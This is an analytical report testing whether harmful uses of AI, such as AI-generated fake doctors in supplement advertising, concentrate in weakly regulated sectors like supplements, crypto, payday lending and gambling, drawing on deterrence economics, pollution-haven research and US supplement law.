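# Do Harmful Uses of AI Gather Where Regulation Is Weakest? Evidence from Supplements, Crypto, Payday Lending and Gambling

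## The claim and the four industries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve dietary supplements or their labels before sale. Cara Welch, the director of its supplement office, said in an agency podcast that most supplements can lawfully reach the market "without FDA even knowing". A seller can then promote the product with an AI-generated video of a doctor who does not exist. The video is illegal if the doctor makes false claims, but no regulator has to see it before the public does. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* traces press reports of such videos back to March 2025 and describes the accounts behind them as still thriving in 2026.

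A drug maker has to do more before it can sell its product. It runs three phases of clinical trials on growing numbers of people. Then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the FDA reviews whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods are adequate. The drug maker needs approval for the product and the claims on its label, but usually not for each advertisement. In most cases, federal law does not let the FDA require companies to submit prescription drug advertising for review in advance; they only have to submit it when it goes public.

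Differences like this one suggest a general claim, which this report calls the concentration claim: harmful uses of AI appear earlier and more often, relative to a sector's size, where oversight is weaker. Dietary supplements, cryptocurrency, payday lending and gambling are obvious places to check it because all four sell risky products to the public and critics describe them as weakly governed. A sector is weakly governed if sellers face few rules before they can sell, or if regulators seldom detect and punish violations.

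### AI, deployment and harm

Predictive AI estimates something about a person or an event, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Generative AI produces text, images, voices or video. The invented doctor, made with generative AI, is an AI-generated endorser, meaning a synthetic or imitated person who promotes a product. Full Fact's *Revealed* documents imitated endorsers in deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of real people. In these videos, academics and doctors appear to recommend supplements.

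Predictive AI is older than generative AI and harder to count. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on how fast AI spreads, draws on a list of about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals. Most of these uses still rely on decades-old statistics, mainly regression. Whether a regression model counts as "AI" is partly a matter of taste, and the number of harmful uses found in lending will vary greatly with the answer. There is less doubt that generative tools count as AI, and they are cheap. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a marketer who adapted a script from another account, ran it through off-the-shelf video and voice tools, and got 1.3 million views on TikTok.

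Deployment means using a system on real people, rather than building or testing it. Some harms appear only then. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical-records company. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Harm to customers covers money they lose, damage to their health, debts or bets they would not otherwise have taken on, and refusals or prices that treat them unfairly. It includes harm to people whom scammers trick into becoming customers, but not harm to workers or neighbours. This is narrower than the scope of AI incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms, mostly from news reports. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, also includes near misses and harm to the environment, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in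 *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

### Five elements of oversight

Oversight has five elements, and an industry can have some without the others. Permission to enter is a licence or registration that a firm needs before it trades. Approval before sale is a review of the product. Routine supervision means inspections, audits and reports while the firm trades. Sanctions are penalties for breaking the rules, such as fines, loss of a licence and sometimes imprisonment. Redress is a way for customers to get their money back. An industry's oversight score is its rating on all five elements.

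Few industries lack all five. Even supplements, which people often call "unregulated", have some of them. *FDA oversight of dietary supplements*, from the Natural Products Association, a trade group, says the FDA can remove hazardous ingredients from the market and generally reviews new ones before sale. The group has an interest in saying so, but it is largely right about the law. Welch also told the FDA podcast that certain new ingredients need a safety submission at least 75 days before marketing, and that inspectors visit factories.

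The bigger problem is the gap between what the rules require and what a seller can expect to happen after breaking them. Welch described a market of more than 100,000 products and limited resources for analysing them. Her agency first tests products that may have injured somebody, then those it suspects of breaking the law, and uses what is left for routine samples. The law already forbids supplement sellers to claim that a product treats or cures a disease, so a fake doctor who promises a cure breaks an existing rule, but it is unclear whether anybody will enforce it.

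A regulatory gap is a harmful practice that no rule covers, or one covered by a rule that nobody enforces. Legislators can fill a missing rule with a statute, but enforcing an existing rule takes inspectors, money or information. To get such information, the FDA supports requiring companies to list every supplement and its ingredients with the agency.

### Why critics call these industries weakly governed

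About three quarters of Americans take supplements. Complaints about them mostly concern the lack of approval. A 1994 law classes supplements as food, and according to the FDA, the law generally doesn't require firms to give the agency their evidence of safety before selling them.

Cryptocurrency firms sell tokens and trading services over the internet, often across borders, and moving to a country with friendlier rules can be cheap. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026), a study of early token sales, calls them "globally accessible and mobile by design". A customer who sends coins to a thief usually has no bank to reverse the payment. Public-health researchers have begun to study crypto the way they study gambling, for example in *An assessment of cryptocurrencies as a global commercial determinant of health*.

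Payday lenders make small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States, the limits on these loans vary widely by state, and firms dispute which products they cover. A current example is earned wage access, which provides small cash advances on a coming paycheck, usually through an app. Critics class the advances as payday loans, while many providers say they are not loans. Arranging a business to fall under the laxer of two sets of rules is called regulatory arbitrage. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) reviews the rules for AI across consumer finance to find material gaps in protection.

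*Young people's views about the use of celebrities and social media influencers* argues that the lack of strong global rules helped the gambling industry develop new products with wide appeal to younger gamblers. Offshore sites are a second problem, because they take customers in countries where they hold no licence and whose regulators have little power over them.

The four industries are not weakly regulated everywhere. Some countries license gambling tightly, and a licensed casino there may deal with its regulator more than most businesses do. Rules on crypto and short-term loans range from near-bans to very little regulation, depending on the jurisdiction. Fraud is illegal everywhere. So "weakly governed" describes an industry in a particular place at a particular time, and a study that treats it as a fixed trait of, say, gambling will go wrong. Some crimes are also hard to assign to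 an industry. A scammer who demands payment in bitcoin may have no connection to any crypto company, and the tally for crypto depends heavily on whether it includes harm that merely passes through the industry.

### Three separate questions

Debates about these industries tend to conflate three questions: whether harmful AI uses concentrate in them, whether these industries give early warning of harms that later spread, and whether policy should therefore target regulatory gaps or what AI models can do.

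Harmful uses of AI could concentrate in these four industries without giving early warning of harm elsewhere. For example, a system that learns which free bet brings a struggling gambler back could do great damage and never turn up outside gambling. An early-warning site is a sector that people watch because a harmful AI use may show there before it spreads. A sector could do that job with only a few early cases, even if most of the eventual harm fell on bank customers. Its usefulness depends on the lead time, which is the time between the first documented harm at the site and the first comparable harm elsewhere. A lead time of a week is close to useless, however many cases there are.

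The concentration claim does not by itself settle what policy should be. Use-based regulation attaches rules to an AI system's purpose and to whoever uses it, while capability-based regulation attaches them to a model because of what it can do or how much computing power went into training it. Someone could accept the concentration claim and still doubt that closing gaps would help much, because of displacement, in which a harmful practice moves to another seller, sector or country after rules tighten. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats displacement as the normal response of firms under constraint. They shift functions across borders or replace a regulated practice with a less visible one, and the harm re-emerges elsewhere. This account is theoretical, and how often displacement happens is an empirical question. Someone could also reject the concentration claim and still want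 the gaps closed because unenforced law is bad for customers.

### Who has argued it, and who doubts it

Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry, states the concentration claim most plainly. She told 404 Media that the marketers behind a wave of AI-generated supplement videos "could have chosen anything to sell" and that it was interesting they chose such an unregulated market. She may be right about their motives, but one of the marketers explained the choice in a video by pointing to demand. He said that Americans worry about their health and that older customers make "an extremely profitable niche". Weak regulation and strong demand could each explain why invented doctors were used to sell beetroot powder, and this case cannot separate their effects. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from a competitor's lawsuit, and the company behind the brand says the suit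 offers no facts to show that the company induced the videos.

Consumer groups make a broader version of the argument. The Consumer Federation of America sees underregulated technology at every stage of a scam, from the data brokers who sell personal details to the advertising platforms that carry the pitch. But some of the group's own evidence is hard to reconcile with the concentration claim (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission rose from just over 325,000 in 2001 to about 6.5 million in 2024. Banks are among the most closely supervised businesses, yet the group says that criminals increasingly move stolen money through mainstream financial institutions and payment apps. In public health, *Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries* attributes the reach of industries such as tobacco and gambling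 to gaps in government regulation, though it does not focus on AI.

Writers on AI policy have mostly applied the idea to countries and public authorities. *Decolonial AI* (2020) describes organisations that test predictive systems abroad because safeguards are missing there, a practice known as ethics dumping; its example is the political data firm Cambridge Analytica in Kenya and Nigeria. The Internet Governance Forum's *Technological Violence and High-Risk Border Experiments* (2023) makes a similar argument about borders. Aguilar (2026), in *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, accuses AI companies of exploiting legal grey areas, citing cases involving data labour, training data and gas turbines without permits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), which calls for protections across the whole economy, comes closest to the four industries. According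 to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute is concerned that "large swathes" of the British economy are unregulated or only partly regulated, so nobody clearly has the job of scrutinising AI there. Such gaps in coverage do not by themselves show that more harm happens in those places.

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studied automation in American welfare programmes, is a good advocate for the early-warning version of the claim. In Adler-Bell's interview *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (2018), she recalled a woman whose caseworker tracked her purchases through her benefit card. The woman told her that middle-class people should pay attention because "they're coming for you next". But welfare offices have many rules, so weak regulation can hardly be the whole explanation. Welfare recipients also had little power to refuse,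 and many payday borrowers are in a similar position. A serious rival to the concentration claim is that harmful AI may follow desperate customers, and that the markets serving them just happen to be weakly regulated.

Evidence that regulation slows AI adoption gives the claim some indirect support. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds that safety concerns strongly limit how fast AI is adopted in highly consequential tasks, and that regulation often enforces these limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. If closely supervised sectors have to wait, the others adopt AI first almost by default. But *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) places finance and insurance among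 the leading American adopters, so close supervision does not reliably mean late adoption.

Incident records do not clearly support the claim either. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the most affected domains in one set of incident data as information and communication, transport, law enforcement, public administration, health and social work, and retail. None of the four industries is on the list, though supplement sales may well be counted under retail. This is weak evidence, because Mengesha and colleagues warn that incidents in regulated sectors are more likely to enter a database, while slow and diffuse harm in unregulated domains often goes unrecorded.

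Counting AI-specific rules can make a sector look less regulated than it is. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 federal AI documents with the judgments of 272 experts. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that cover fraud and scams mention the sector. But the count mostly leaves out general financial law, and Hung and colleagues caution that thin AI-specific coverage does not prove inadequate governance. Their categories are also too broad to test the concentration claim, since they group payday lenders with the largest banks.

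Other skeptics think the regulatory gaps are smaller than claimed. Lawfare reports that people who want to roll back AI regulation argue that existing consumer protection law already covers many of the most worrisome risks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the related claim that AI development moves to lax countries, and notes that China, supposedly one of them, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023. That objection is strong against claims about where companies build models, but much weaker against claims about supplement marketers, who only need to rent one.

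People assume the concentration claim far more often than they test it, and they support it mainly with cases, theory and counts of documents. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* tests a related idea, whether token sales moved to Europe after American securities regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, but it studies where sales took place, not harmful uses of AI. A direct test would need the rate of AI harm in several sectors, a measure of each sector's size, and an oversight rating that nobody adjusted after seeing the harm.

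## Putting the claim in a form that evidence can refute

Almost nothing can refute the concentration claim if its supporters can decide, after seeing the evidence, which sectors were weakly governed and which harms were due to AI. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies how weak oversight would lead to more harmful uses of AI and what else could produce the same pattern.

### How weak oversight could lead to harmful AI

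The simplest mechanism is a low expected penalty. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction, and U is the value the offender places on money. Lowering p or f makes the offence more attractive. A supplement seller who advertises with an invented doctor faces a low p if the regulator has few inspectors, even if the fine is large.

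Whether the probability of punishment (p) or its severity (f) matters more depends on attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral person responds equally to a 10% rise in either, a person who enjoys risk responds more to p, and a cautious person responds more to f. Judges have long said that certainty of punishment deters people better than severity, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like risk. The evidence on companies is thinner, but it also suggests that monitoring deters them better than threats of punishment. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, such as consistent inspections, significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently.

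Weak oversight may also change who enters a sector, because dishonest sellers who can choose where to work have a reason to go where nobody checks. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) followed American financial advisers who left the brokerage industry. A little over a third kept working under at least one other set of regulators. Advisers were significantly more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those who had committed it disproportionately ended up under state insurance regulators, whose rules are highly fragmented.

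A later study by the same three researchers comes close to an experiment. In 2018 and 2019 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, proposed rules to nudge "bad" brokers out. According to Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's regime. Most of them stayed in financial services, and 98% now hold state registrations to sell insurance. Those who had committed misconduct under FINRA also committed more misconduct than usual in insurance. This is good evidence that bad actors sort themselves by regulator, though the study is not about AI.

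Legitimate businesses also sort toward weaker regulation. *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations* (Frame, Mihov and Sanz, 2020) found that American bank groups were more likely to run subsidiaries in countries with weaker regulation and supervision. Still, firms with bad records seem to be more sensitive to the rules. Gray and Shadbegian (2002) found that American paper companies placed smaller shares of their production in states with strict environmental rules, and that companies that often broke those rules responded more strongly than companies that usually complied.

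The third mechanism is the lack of an approval step. A reviewer can stop a bad product before it reaches customers, even if the seller isn't afraid of being punished. Review can also catch honest mistakes, which penalties handle badly because they won't deter a lender from using a model it doesn't know is faulty. But approval helps only if the reviewer examines whatever causes the harm. Drug approval usually doesn't extend to individual advertisements, so it would not directly stop an invented doctor from promoting an approved drug. It discourages such advertisements indirectly, because a company that has spent years getting a drug approved has a lot to lose, and sellers who want a quick profit rarely get a drug approved at all.

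Competition is the fourth mechanism. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that markets reward trickery as readily as they reward good products. If exploiting a customer weakness yields more than the usual profit, "someone will take advantage of it", as ProMarket's *Robert J. Shiller on Competition and Phishing* quotes them. They call the result a phishing equilibrium. A firm that refuses to exploit the weakness loses business to one that does, and Shiller told ProMarket that competition makes the problem worse. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, makes a similar argument about costs. When unethical conduct is cheaper, competition lowers prices and owners' incomes, and owners with less money are less willing to pay for ethical conduct. Shleifer adds that competition might have the opposite effect in the long run, because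 it promotes growth and richer people are willing to pay more for ethics.

One large dataset fits this account. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analyses 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The parallel with supplements is only partial, because these customers wanted the illegal service and other people breathed the exhaust, whereas people who buy a useless supplement don't want to be deceived.

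Critics say the phishing argument proves too much. Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* points out that if trickery always won, it would be sensible to avoid markets altogether. In many markets, competition, cultural norms and regulation together keep trickery in check. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theory paper, finds that honest traders have an advantage under some conditions. These objections help the concentration claim, because if trickery won everywhere, oversight would make no difference and harmful AI would be evenly spread. Competition supports the claim only if strong supervision stops firms from competing through trickery and weak supervision lets them.

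### When a harmful use pays

A simple formula combines these mechanisms. If a firm is neutral about risk, Becker's expected utility reduces to Y − p × f, so the firm breaks the law when the extra profit exceeds p × f. Adding two further costs gives a condition for adopting a harmful use of AI:

extra profit > p × F + R + K

Here p is the chance of being sanctioned and F is the penalty. R is the firm's expected loss of licence or reputation, already weighted by its probability. K is the cost of compliance and entry, which the firm pays whether or not it is caught. A firm willing to break the law may skip some compliance costs, so K should include only those it can't avoid, such as a licence, an outside audit or an approval application. If a reviewer would reject the use outright, K is effectively infinite.

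Suppose a supplement seller and a bank each consider an advertising campaign in which an AI-generated expert makes false claims. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Supplement seller | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Chance of sanction (p) | 2% | 30% |
| Penalty (F) | $500,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | $10,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Expected loss of licence or reputation (R) | $20,000 | $10,000,000 |
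| Compliance and entry (K) | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total expected cost | $35,000 | $17,000,000 |
| Does the campaign pay? | Yes | No |

The bank would earn 25 times as much from the campaign as the supplement seller, but it should still expect to lose money by running it. For each dollar of extra profit, the bank expects $3.40 in costs, while the supplement seller expects less than 18 cents.

The regulator would have to raise p from 2% to 35% to deter the supplement seller through detection alone, or raise the fine to $8.75 million to do it through fines alone. A small company almost certainly can't pay that much, and its owner could close it and start another. So for small sellers, the size of the fine soon stops mattering, and deterrence depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. More than half of the bank's expected cost, by contrast, comes from R. A bank's charter and good name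 are worth a lot to it, and it keeps them only by staying in business for a long time.

In Becker's formula, convicted offenders keep the income from their offence, but FindLaw's entry on the economics of crime gives a version in which they lose it. For a risk-neutral firm that must refund its customers when caught, the left side of the condition becomes (1 − p) × extra profit. When p is 2%, this reduces the supplement seller's expected gain only from $200,000 to $196,000. Refunds protect customers well only if the regulator catches a good share of offenders.

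The condition fits deliberate misuse best. Becker says the approach needs no "lightning-fast calculation", and a marketer who has watched competitors get away with using fake doctors for a year can estimate p well enough. The condition fits badly where a firm doesn't realise its system harms people.

### What else could explain the pattern

The concentration claim concerns the right side of the condition, where weak oversight makes harmful uses cheap. Several rival explanations concern the left side, where other factors make harmful uses unusually profitable. If one of them is correct, supplements, crypto, payday lending and gambling could have many harmful uses of AI that tighter oversight would have done little to prevent.

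Harmful AI may appear in these sectors because they are digital and rich in data. An online casino records every bet, and a lending app can read a borrower's bank account, so both can use AI sooner than businesses with less data. If this explains the pattern, harmless AI should also arrive early in these sectors, and heavily supervised online businesses such as internet banks should resemble them. If the concentration claim is right, a larger share of the AI in weakly governed sectors should be harmful. Payday lending allows a cleaner comparison because some lenders use shops and others use apps, often under the same state law. A large difference in harmful AI use between the two would favour the digital explanation.

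High margins are another possible explanation. A powder that costs a few dollars and sells for fifty leaves plenty of money for advertising, whether or not it is AI-generated. If margins are the cause, harmful uses of AI should be more common within a single sector for expensive "miracle" formulas than for cheap vitamins, and should also appear in profitable industries with strict regulators. However, easy entry normally brings in competitors and pushes margins down, so a sector with few entry rules and lasting high margins probably has customers who can't easily judge what they are buying.

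Customers who are ill, in debt or addicted may respond to a pitch that others would ignore. If harmful AI follows these customers, as the welfare example suggested, it should also appear in supervised businesses, such as banks that sell overdrafts to the same people who use payday loans. We should also expect wealthy and well-informed customers within a weakly governed sector to suffer much less. The concentration claim alone gives no reason to expect either pattern.

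An affiliate marketer paid by commission earns more when a fake endorsement increases sales, but the brand may have to pay the fine. So harmful uses of AI should be common among commissioned sellers even in closely supervised industries such as insurance, and rare among salaried staff even in weakly governed ones. One could test this by comparing a company's in-house advertisements with those of its affiliates, since the product and the regulator are the same.

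The most awkward rival explanation is that fraud was already common in these sectors before AI, so AI harm may just follow the existing pattern as scammers adopt new tools. To test this, an analyst can compare the ratio of AI harm to earlier fraud across sectors. If the ratio is about the same in all of them, AI has added nothing to the old pattern. But the analyst can't simply adjust for earlier fraud and check whether oversight still has an effect, because weak oversight may have caused that fraud. The adjustment would then remove part of the effect under study. A more informative test is whether total fraud grew faster in weakly governed sectors after cheap generative tools arrived.

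These explanations are compatible, and payday lending probably fits several of them. A comparison of ten sectors can't separate all five rival explanations, so most of the evidence has to come from comparisons that hold some of them constant.

### Scoring oversight

One way to rate oversight is to give a sector 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the five elements. A 0 means the sector has no requirement, or has one that hardly ever affects a seller in practice. A 1 means the requirement covers only some products or sellers, or the regulator applies it irregularly. A 2 means the requirement covers nearly all sellers and the regulator applies it routinely.

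Here is how American dietary supplements and American banks might score.

| Element | Supplements | Banks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to enter | 0 | 2 | A supplement brand needs no licence to sell; a bank needs a charter |
| Approval before sale | 1 | 0 | Certain new supplement ingredients need a safety submission; most bank products need no prior review |
| Routine supervision | 1 | 2 | The FDA inspects some factories and tests some products; examiners visit banks regularly |
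| Sanctions | 1 | 2 | The FDA can act against supplement sellers but has limited resources; bank regulators can fine or close a bank |
| Redress | 0 | 2 | Supplement buyers have no dedicated scheme; bank customers have deposit insurance and rights to dispute transactions |
| Total | 3 | 8 | |

With equal weights, banks score far higher than supplements. But supplements score higher on approval before sale. If approval gets 70% of the weight and the other elements 7.5% each, supplements average 0.85 and banks 0.6. The ranking flips once approval gets more than 60% of the weight. Few people would give it that much, so the order of these two sectors is fairly secure.

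It also depends on the approval score for supplements, which is debatable. A stricter scorer might give them 0, since most products reach the market without any review. Banks would then score at least as high as supplements on every element, so no choice of weights could put supplements ahead.

The ranking of sectors with similar totals depends more on the weights. Prescription drugs might score 9, with 2 points on every element except redress, which gets 1 because injured patients can sue but have to prove their case. Banks, with 8, would overtake them if redress had more than twice the weight of approval. So it makes sense to publish the weights before collecting data on harm, have at least two people score each sector separately, and report whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. The evidence on corporate deterrence gives some reason to weight routine supervision heavily,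 but it comes from studies of other offences.

A count of fines or inspections would be a poor substitute for this judgment, because a hundred fines could result from either a strict regulator or a crooked industry. The harm under study would then help determine the oversight score. Economists studying pollution made a version of this mistake for years.

### Lessons from pollution havens

The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict environmental rules in rich countries push dirty industries to countries with laxer rules. It is probably the best-studied claim similar to the concentration claim, and for a long time researchers had trouble finding the effect. Many compared industries at a single point in time and found that those with high pollution-control costs lost little business to foreign producers. Some found that these industries exported more. One common explanation was that pollution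 control costs too little to matter. Another was that regulation makes firms innovate, which lowers their costs.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, blamed the method instead. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Environmental rules take many forms and authorities don't always enforce them, so no single number measures how strict they are. Researchers therefore estimated strictness from an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of the value it adds. Levinson and Taylor found three problems with this measure.

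First, industries differ in ways that the data don't show. Canada has an advantage in natural-resource industries, which are dirty, and Mexico in labour-intensive ones, which are fairly clean. In data from a single point in time, the United States therefore seemed to import clean goods from Mexico, where rules were lax, and dirty goods from Canada, where they were strict.

Another problem was that spending on pollution control depends partly on trade. Foreign costs and rules affect which goods Americans still make at home, so they affect both measured spending and imports.

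The third problem comes from grouping different industries together. When stricter rules drive the dirtiest producers in a group out of business, the cleaner ones remain and the group's average spending falls. This makes the rules look milder than they are in the groups where they have had the most effect.

Looking at changes over time removes the fixed differences between industries. In the snapshot for Mexico, the coefficient linking pollution costs to net imports was −0.019, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and has the wrong sign for a pollution haven. When Levinson and Taylor compared changes between 1977 and 1986, it was +0.077, significant only at the 10% level. Their fuller model, which used every year and allowed for fixed differences between industries, gave 0.064 for Mexico and 0.529 for Canada. The Canadian estimate means that when an industry's pollution costs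 rose by one percentage point of value added, net imports from Canada rose by about half a percentage point of the industry's shipments.

To deal with the other two problems, Levinson and Taylor needed something that changed an industry's regulatory costs without affecting its trade in any other way. American states set much environmental policy, and industries cluster in different states. So they predicted each industry's costs from the incomes of the states where it was based in 1977 and from the pollution that other industries produced there. For example, a paper mill may face tighter rules because nearby chemical plants pollute the air, a reason unrelated to foreign competition in paper. With this correction, the coefficients rose to 0.144 for Mexico and 0.792 for Canada, and pollution costs accounted for roughly 10% of the growth in trade for the average industry.

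The corrected figures are less certain than they look, because every set of predictors failed a standard test of whether it was unrelated to the unexplained part of trade. But the corrected coefficients stayed above the uncorrected ones in every alternative version that Levinson and Taylor tried, and the change of sign for Mexico doesn't depend on the disputed predictors.

Later research has found pollution havens in some places but not others. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) studied a stricter American limit on airborne lead that applied from 2009. Airborne lead fell sharply near the affected plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, Mexican recycling plants increased production, and birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants. But *Concerns About Green Regulation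 Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (Saleem and Gozgor, 2026) reports that rigorous tests find only weak support in trade between South Asia and rich countries, which looks like a textbook case. It concludes that the effect depends heavily on how easily an industry can move. A cement plant can hardly move, but a person making fake-doctor videos needs only a laptop and a new account, so harmful AI should be easier to displace than most pollution. This prediction comes from theory, which has a mixed record here. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed predictions of what share of the emissions cut by carbon trading would reappear elsewhere. The average prediction was 27%, with a range from −8% to 90%. Studies of actual outcomes found that some investment had moved, but their results on trade in goods were mixed.

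Comparing harmful uses of AI across sectors at a single point in time can mislead. Governments regulate drugs strictly because drugs can kill people, and they often write new rules after a scandal. Strictly regulated sectors may therefore contain the most dangerous products, and a simple comparison could find little link between weak oversight and harmful AI even if weak oversight does cause it. The comparison can also overstate the effect of weak oversight, for instance if a sector that profits from vulnerable customers uses the money to lobby against regulation. Grouping products by sector creates another problem. If a crackdown makes the worst supplement sellers relabel their powders as cosmetics, the supplement sector looks cleaner although customers are no better off.

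### Four predictions to check

The concentration claim makes four predictions, and some are much harder for the rival explanations to match than others.

**Differences between sectors.** If the claim is true, sectors with lower oversight scores should have higher rates of harmful AI use per customer or per dollar of sales. Equal or higher rates in closely supervised sectors would be strong evidence against the claim, unless better reporting explains them. Finding the predicted pattern would be weaker evidence for it, because every rival explanation also predicts high rates in these four industries.

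If the claim is true, firms under weaker oversight should misuse AI more than firms in the same sector that sell similar products to similar customers under stricter oversight. Researchers can test this by comparing offshore gambling sites with licensed ones, or payday lenders in lenient states with those in strict states. Such comparisons largely control for how digital the firms are, their profit margins and their customers. Dishonest firms may have chosen the lenient states, but that is one of the ways weak oversight is supposed to concentrate harm. Following the same people or companies across regulators, as the studies of financial advisers did, helps to tell whether weak oversight only attracts bad behaviour or also creates it. If firms behave alike under strict and weak oversight, weak oversight can't have much effect.

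**Timing.** Harmful uses should appear sooner in weakly governed sectors, counting from when a tool became cheap and widely available. But if harmless uses of the same tool appeared equally early, the sector may just be quick to adopt technology. The first harmful cases may also go undocumented for years in a sector that nobody inspects, which would make the claim look weaker than it is.

**Response to rule changes.** When a regulator tightens oversight of one sector, harmful uses of AI there should fall compared with similar sectors whose rules stayed the same, and they should rise when oversight loosens. Rival explanations are least likely to predict this pattern, because a new inspection programme doesn't make customers less desperate or a business less digital. The best test cases are changes that AI harm did not prompt, such as a court ruling or a budget cut across a whole agency, because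 when a regulator acts at the peak of a scandal, harm may fall afterwards anyway.

Researchers also have to look for the harm in other sectors. If they had followed only brokers, they would have counted FINRA's proposals as a success and missed the people who now sell insurance. If harmful AI use falls in one sector and rises by the same amount in another with weaker oversight, that supports the claim about where harm gathers, but customers as a whole are no safer. If harmful use doesn't change at all when the rules do, even when p rises substantially, the concentration claim has failed its best test, and one of the rival explanations probably fits the pattern better.

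## Supplements: invented doctors and unproven remedies

The evidence on supplements falls well short of these tests. Most of it comes from journalists and fact-checkers who went looking for AI-generated endorsers, and the rest comes from a lawsuit and some letters from regulators. It shows fairly well how the business works and which rules the sellers break, but not how common AI-generated endorsers are.

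### What American law lets a seller claim

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) lets a company say what its product does for the body, but not that it treats a disease. A seller can claim without anyone's approval that beetroot powder supports healthy circulation, which is a structure/function claim, but "treats high blood pressure" would be a forbidden disease claim. The seller must have evidence for a structure/function claim but doesn't have to show it to the FDA before selling the product. The label must also state in bold type that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product isn't meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. The FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) quotes the full disclaimer.

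The government mostly acts after a supplement is on sale. A product whose label breaks the rules is "misbranded", which can lead to seizure of the stock, a court order halting production or sales, or criminal penalties, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising and can sue over claims that a seller can't support. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) describes one such complaint, over claims that a supplement improves mood, reduces anxiety and helps with weight loss. An invented doctor would add a second deception to a case like that, but the FTC could sue over the unsupported claims alone.

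A regulation requires the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a structure/function claim. In its letter of 11 December 2025, the FDA told companies that it would stop enforcing this rule while it considers changing it, and acknowledged that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced it. The change is limited, since labels must still carry the disclaimer and link it to each claim, for example with an asterisk.

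The disclaimer does little against AI-generated advertising, because the claim is in a video and the disclaimer is on the product. *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes an example found among 250 AI-generated Instagram profiles. An avatar called Felipe, whose profile mentions cardiology, told viewers that a drink of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric could spare them the cost of insulin or metformin, a diabetes drug. The video had 3.1 million views and also promoted a yerba mate product. Viewers who followed the link to Amazon would find a warning there that the FDA had not evaluated it.

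A bill in Congress would give regulators better information about supplements. H.R. 8370, introduced in the House on 20 April 2026, would require companies to list every supplement with the FDA, along with its label, its ingredients and the name of a responsible company. The public could search most of the list. Unlisted products would be misbranded, but the bill expressly rules out approval before sale, according to Epstein Becker Green. Senator Richard Durbin has a similar bill in the Senate. The FDA has supported mandatory listing in the past, but Health Law Advisor reports that Cara Welch, its supplement director, told an industry webinar that the agency's plans for 2026 did not include a renewed push for it. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

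Many online supplement brands belong to anonymous companies, and a list would make it easier to find out who is behind them. But the bill covers claims on labels and package inserts, and the invented doctors' claims appear on TikTok.

### A stricter country

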